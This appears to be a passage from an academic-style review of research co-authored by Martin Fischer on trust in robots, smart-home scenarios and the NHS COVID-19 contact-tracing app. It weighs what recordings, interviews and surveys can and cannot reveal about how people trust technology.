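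Filming staff as they used the robots could not have answered this question, because they used them too little. A robot left on its dock looks the same whether people distrust it, have forgotten it or have no reason to go anywhere with it. Researchers could film the video calls that staff made instead, but a recording of a successful call wouldn't show whether anyone had considered the robot first. Interviews can uncover those reasons, though they rely on what people remember and choose to say. In this case they also guard against the easy mistake of taking low use as a sign of low trust, since none of the three findings is that staff distrusted the robots.

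For *'Being in on the Action' in Mobile Robotic Telepresence* (2023), Boudouraki, Fischer and colleagues also interviewed seven people who had kept using telepresence robots long term, drawing on phenomenology instead of ethnomethodology. These users felt present when they could join in and others treated them as present, though they did not feel as if they were really there. They also described standing out and being treated as outsiders.

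Fischer's more recent robot research has moved into museums. In *Acceptability, Acceptance and Adoption of Telepresence Robots in Museums* (2025), Cameron, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues, including Fischer, studied what museum professionals think of these robots. Acceptability usually means how people judge a technology before using it, acceptance how they respond after trying it, and adoption whether they use it routinely. Telepresence robots could make museums more accessible, but staff help decide whether visitors ever meet one, and filming visitors would not capture that decision. The study relies on professionals' accounts, so it can't show how they would behave with a robot in a busy gallery. For *Please Follow Me to the Next Stop* (2025), Reyes-Cruz, Boudouraki and colleagues, again including Fischer, put a robot guide into a UK museum. Their case study covers how the tour was planned and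 run as well as the research.

### Work by the people nearby

In all these settings, people could rely on a system only because somebody did work to support it. Bystanders do this even for a robot that nobody is controlling. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), an ethnomethodological study that did not involve Fischer, uses recordings of visitors with a Pepper robot at a Paris science museum in July 2022. When an exchange was going wrong, a bystander would often describe what the robot had just done as a social action, so that the person facing it could respond. For example, if Pepper raised an arm and a child looked puzzled, a parent might say that it was waving hello.

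The amount of work people had to do varied a great deal, although it is fair to object that researchers who look for such work will always find some. AtomicOrchid players who could stay with their partners usually just read the instruction and went, and Agent B charged its battery with no help beyond a booking. People had more to do when AtomicOrchid's agent split up a team, or when a driver couldn't tell whether anyone was listening.

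This makes it harder to know what people are rating when they rate a system. The driver who couldn't get round the table reached her last piece of paper because her partner moved a chair. If she had filled in a questionnaire on how much she could depend on the robot, her answer would have partly reflected her partner's help.

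## Studying trust through workshops, surveys and observed conduct

Fischer has also co-authored studies based on what people say they think. In one, people argued about an imaginary house, and in another they answered a questionnaire about a real phone app. Neither involved filming anyone, so they can help show how much recordings of people's conduct add.

### Breaching a home that does not exist

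*Breaching the future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019), which Fischer co-authored, examined what people would expect of a home that ran itself. Nobody had built such a home, so the researchers couldn't film people living in one. They adapted Garfinkel's breaching experiments by showing people slides about a man called Donald instead of behaving strangely themselves.

Each scenario had an ideal version and a broken one. In the ideal version of the first scenario, Donald's house regulates its own temperature while he gets on with more important things. In the broken version, the windows open without explanation and seemingly at random. Other scenarios covered automatic shopping, energy use and the monitoring of Donald's habits. In an early draft, the house sends his car away for recycling overnight because of its emissions and orders him a bicycle.

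Thirty-two people took part in two focus groups of about 75 minutes each. Twenty worked at the researchers' university and were offered free pizza to take part, and the other 12 were attending the 2016 Mozilla Festival, a technology event. They saw the ideal house first, then the broken one, and then discussed whether they would live there.

Garfinkel observed that people have "little or nothing to say" when asked directly about their background expectancies. The scenarios get round this by giving people faults to correct. Few people could list what they expect of a window, but one participant knew at once that she wouldn't want hers opening while she was out, however hot it was. Another thought of traffic noise, and a third thought of bees. The breach was gentler than Garfinkel's. People liked the idea of the house at first, dismissed its faults as teething troubles, and began to object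 only when they imagined it in their own lives.

Nilsson and colleagues sort these expectations into several kinds, including two kinds of accountability. A system is computationally accountable if people can tell what it is doing and why. One man said the system was not behaving properly if the windows seemed to open at random. He wasn't asking for engineering details, and another participant pointed out that everyone lives with a gas boiler they don't understand. Social accountability is about whether an action is appropriate given who is there and what they are doing. The woman who was out would object to an open window even if she knew why the house had opened it.

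The discussion of automatic shopping shows why the distinction matters for trust. A researcher described products arriving at Donald's door that he had not ordered. A participant called Jill remarked that they were all assuming "that you trust your house". John then gave an example in which the washing machine breaks and the house orders a spare part from one particular supplier. Donald can see what the house did and that it did so because the machine was broken. But the part may wear out sooner than a rival's, and the house may have chosen it because the manufacturer profits. A fuller account of the fault would not help Donald, who needs to know whose interests the house is serving. He could score high on a questionnaire about how well he understood the system and still have good reason not to trust it.

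Jill's remark comes close to trust in Garfinkel's sense. She had noticed something the group was taking for granted to have the discussion at all.

The analysis was ethnomethodological, but the study did not take place in the wild. The researchers recorded only audio, and the systems were imaginary, so no participant had to deal with a broken washing machine. In the laundry study, by contrast, people left a battery entirely to a software agent and hardly thought about it. A workshop about the same agent might well have prompted sharp questions about who benefited from the battery.

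Nilsson and colleagues defend their small sample by arguing that background expectancies belong to any competent adult, not just the 32 people who voiced them. This argument is convincing for the open window but less so for suspicion of manufacturers, which may be more common among the academics and IT professionals who took part. One exchange also suggests that expectations depend on a person's circumstances. When a participant called Sam complained that the scenarios were unrealistic, another replied that social housing landlords already put up solar panels without asking the tenants.

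### A questionnaire about the NHS COVID-19 app

Nilsson and colleagues had little enthusiasm for the Technology Acceptance Model, a survey model that explains people's intention to use a technology by factors such as perceived usefulness and ease of use. They noted that critics found it too generic and too limited in scope. Less than two years later, Fischer and another group of colleagues based a survey on the model.

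The survey was about the NHS COVID-19 app, which the UK government released in September 2020. The app used Bluetooth to detect which phones had been close together and told people to self-isolate if they had been near someone who tested positive. The polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 1,001 UK residents aged 16 to 75 in December 2020 for *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues, 2021). The researchers added trust as a factor to an extended version of the model. Most of the answers were ratings from 1 to 5.

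Of those who had heard of the app, 490 had it on their phones and 264 did not intend to download it. When asked whether the app was "basically trustworthy", those who had it gave an average rating of 4.03, compared with 2.73 among those who did not intend to download it.

Among Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents, 13.9 per cent had downloaded the app and then deleted it, compared with 7.4 per cent of White respondents. The difference looks larger among people who had ever installed the app, at 16 out of 64 compared with 65 out of 505, but these numbers are small. The paper gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either side of the 13.9 per cent. That would be right for all 1,001 respondents, but for a group of 115 the margin is about six points.

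The most interesting result for Fischer's approach suggests a difference between what people intend to do about self-isolation and what they do. Of the 418 app users who had not received a notification, 70.6 per cent said they would follow one entirely. Of the 66 who had received one, 45 per cent said they had done so. The gap is too large to put down to chance, even though the second group was small.

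The comparison does not prove a gap, because it relies on self-reports from different people. Those who received notifications may have had jobs that brought them into contact with more people and made it harder to stay at home. Some may have exaggerated their compliance, in which case the true gap would be wider. The gap may also matter less than it seems. The 66 rated their compliance at 4.06 on average, so those who had not complied entirely must have averaged a little over 3, which indicates partial compliance. Dowthwaite and colleagues wanted to compare the answers with recorded behaviour.

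The trust scores are also harder to interpret because many respondents wrongly thought that people helped the app decide on notifications. People with the app tended to agree that they understood how it worked. But of the 699 people who had it, had deleted it or planned to get it, only 19.5 per cent knew that it decided on notifications without human involvement, and more than half thought that people and the app decided together.

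### What the follow-up found

Fischer also co-authored *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app* (Dowthwaite, Wagner et al., 2022), which combined new analyses of the survey with 12 interviews from August 2020, before the app came out. One interviewee said it would matter to hear from a human being because "they must have checked everything."

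The researchers averaged eight answers into an overall trust score. The average was 3.89 for people who had the app, 3.77 for those who planned to get it, 3.24 for those who had deleted it and 2.78 for those who did not want it. The score also rose with trust in the organisations involved, with correlations of 0.53 for the UK government, 0.50 for big technology companies and 0.47 for the NHS (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Trust in the app seems to have been partly trust in the people behind it.

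Worries about data had almost no relationship with overall trust. Dowthwaite and colleagues found that people used the app despite these worries because they wanted to protect themselves and others.

Two of the eight statements in the trust score were about whether other people would download the app and would self-isolate if told to. Someone could trust the app but not other people, and the average would not show this. Several interviewees did have doubts about other people, including one who thought that "we're very selfish as a nation".

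The paper concludes that trust has a significant effect on whether people adopt the app. The survey can't establish that, because people answered it only once, after they had made their choice. Someone who had used the app for three months without trouble might have come to trust it as a result, and someone who had refused it might have looked for reasons afterwards.

### What surveys do best

Recordings could not have shown that about half the population had the app. Recordings of people using it would also have left out the 264 who didn't want it, and for a public health measure those people matter at least as much as the users. The difference in deletion rates by ethnicity would probably have gone unnoticed, because a researcher who filmed ten households might have seen one person delete the app but couldn't have known whether deletion was more common in some groups than others.

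Surveys can also cover many countries and track change over time. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. If people trust a medical system more than a hiring system, the researchers can therefore rule out the explanation that different sorts of people chose each topic. In 17 of the countries, they could compare some answers with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Because the two surveys questioned different people, the comparison can show that a country has become more wary but not which people changed their minds.

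The results also show that some people use AI without trusting it. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, in The New Times, reports that 66 per cent of people used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least one in five were regular users who were unwilling to trust it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup report on 37 countries, found that both trust and adoption varied widely between countries.

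### What observation adds, and what it misses

The 2025 survey also found that 66 per cent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. That figure could include both someone who pastes a paragraph into a report unread and someone who accepts a recipe because the ingredients look normal. An observer could distinguish these cases and see whether people check more carefully when the answer matters.

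The app survey has a similar gap. Some people who had been told to self-isolate answered elsewhere in the questionnaire that they had received no official advice. Dowthwaite and colleagues infer that these people took the instruction as a suggestion, but they may have thought "official advice" meant a letter or a phone call. A recording from a household where the notification arrived might have settled the question by showing whether anyone rang work or argued about who would do the shopping.

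In a related ethnomethodological study, *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) examined how a regulator, a developer and a cybersecurity expert manage the risks of AI. They found that this work depends on everyday practices that general frameworks, such as impact assessments, leave out.

People often use things they distrust, which makes it hard to study trust by watching use. Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents agreed more strongly than White respondents that they had no choice but to download the app (3.59 against 2.95). If they had the app, they were also more likely to say that their job required it. Video of a person scanning a code at a pub door would not show that they use the app because their employer insists on it.

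An ethnomethodologist can reply that Garfinkel never used "trust" to mean a good opinion of something. The reluctant user still takes for granted that the staff will treat the scan as checking in, and a recording can show that. This is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves out part of the subject, including whether people feel coerced, which a health service would have to ask them.

Recordings may also miss doubts that people keep to themselves. Lenny is a program that wastes telemarketers' time by playing recorded remarks in the voice of a hard-of-hearing old man. Merve Sahin, Marc Relieu and Aurélien Francillon transcribed 200 of its calls, which lasted ten minutes on average. Only 5 per cent of the calls included a remark showing that the caller had realised they were talking to a machine. Some of the other callers may have suspected it and hung up without saying so.

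Ethnomethodologists usually answer that an analyst doesn't need to see people's private doubts, because people in a conversation can't see each other's either. This answer works well for talk but badly for the NHS app, which ran in the background on people's phones. Someone with private doubts could delete the app without telling anyone, and that could stop it from tracing an infection.

Suspicion can also change how people hear an ordinary conversation. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a human-sounding system that telephones businesses to make bookings. When a recording of a restaurant reservation later appeared online, some listeners decided that the caller was a machine, citing a pause of a second and a half and an abrupt manner. Others disagreed, and the caller turned out to be human. Nothing had gone wrong in the call, but the suspicious listeners knew that such machines existed and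 were listening for flaws.

This supports the view that trust is more than a score, since these listeners heard the same pause differently. Researchers could make the same mistake, because the listeners had the whole recording, could replay it as often as they liked, and still got the answer wrong. Conversation analysts try to avoid this by relying on how the people in the call treat one another rather than on an outsider's interpretation of a pause.

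Small samples are the remaining weakness. Ethnomethodologists reply, as Nilsson and colleagues did, that they study the methods and assumptions people share, not rates. A few clear cases can establish that people repeat a request when they think a machine has misheard them. The reply is weaker when groups start from different assumptions. In the app survey, Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents trusted the NHS slightly less than White respondents did, and trusted private contractors more. Families may differ in what they take for granted about a message from the NHS, and researchers need a large sample to find out how far such differences extend.

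### Using the methods together

The app research already combined two methods, using a dozen interviews to shape a survey. One interviewee said that people had got used to "not trusting anybody who rings us", and others wanted proof that any app was official. To see how widely people shared this worry, the researchers asked survey respondents whether it was important to be able to verify that notifications were authentic. The average was 4.08, the highest for any statement about the technology.

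Fischer has also co-authored a call for mixed methods. He and Porcheron were among the 13 organisers of a 2024 workshop on trust in conversational interfaces, such as voice assistants and chatbots. In their proposal, *CUI@CHI 2024*, Desai, Dubiel and colleagues (2024) say that the field has no generally accepted definition of trust. They treat trust and reliance as "attitudes and behaviours" that emerge when people use these systems, and want measures of trust that combine objective and subjective scales. A proposal by 13 people is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks, but it does not suggest that Fischer regards attitudes as irrelevant.

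Combining methods works best when they cover the same people, as the logs and video did in the disaster-response game. In the app survey, one group reported what they intended to do and a different group reported what they had done. A stronger study would question the same people before and after a notification, and ask a few of them to record what happened at home. Some would probably rate the app 2 out of 5 and then stay indoors for the full ten days. The recordings might show whether they stayed in because of the app, out of loyalty to the NHS, or because someone else at home had heard the notification.
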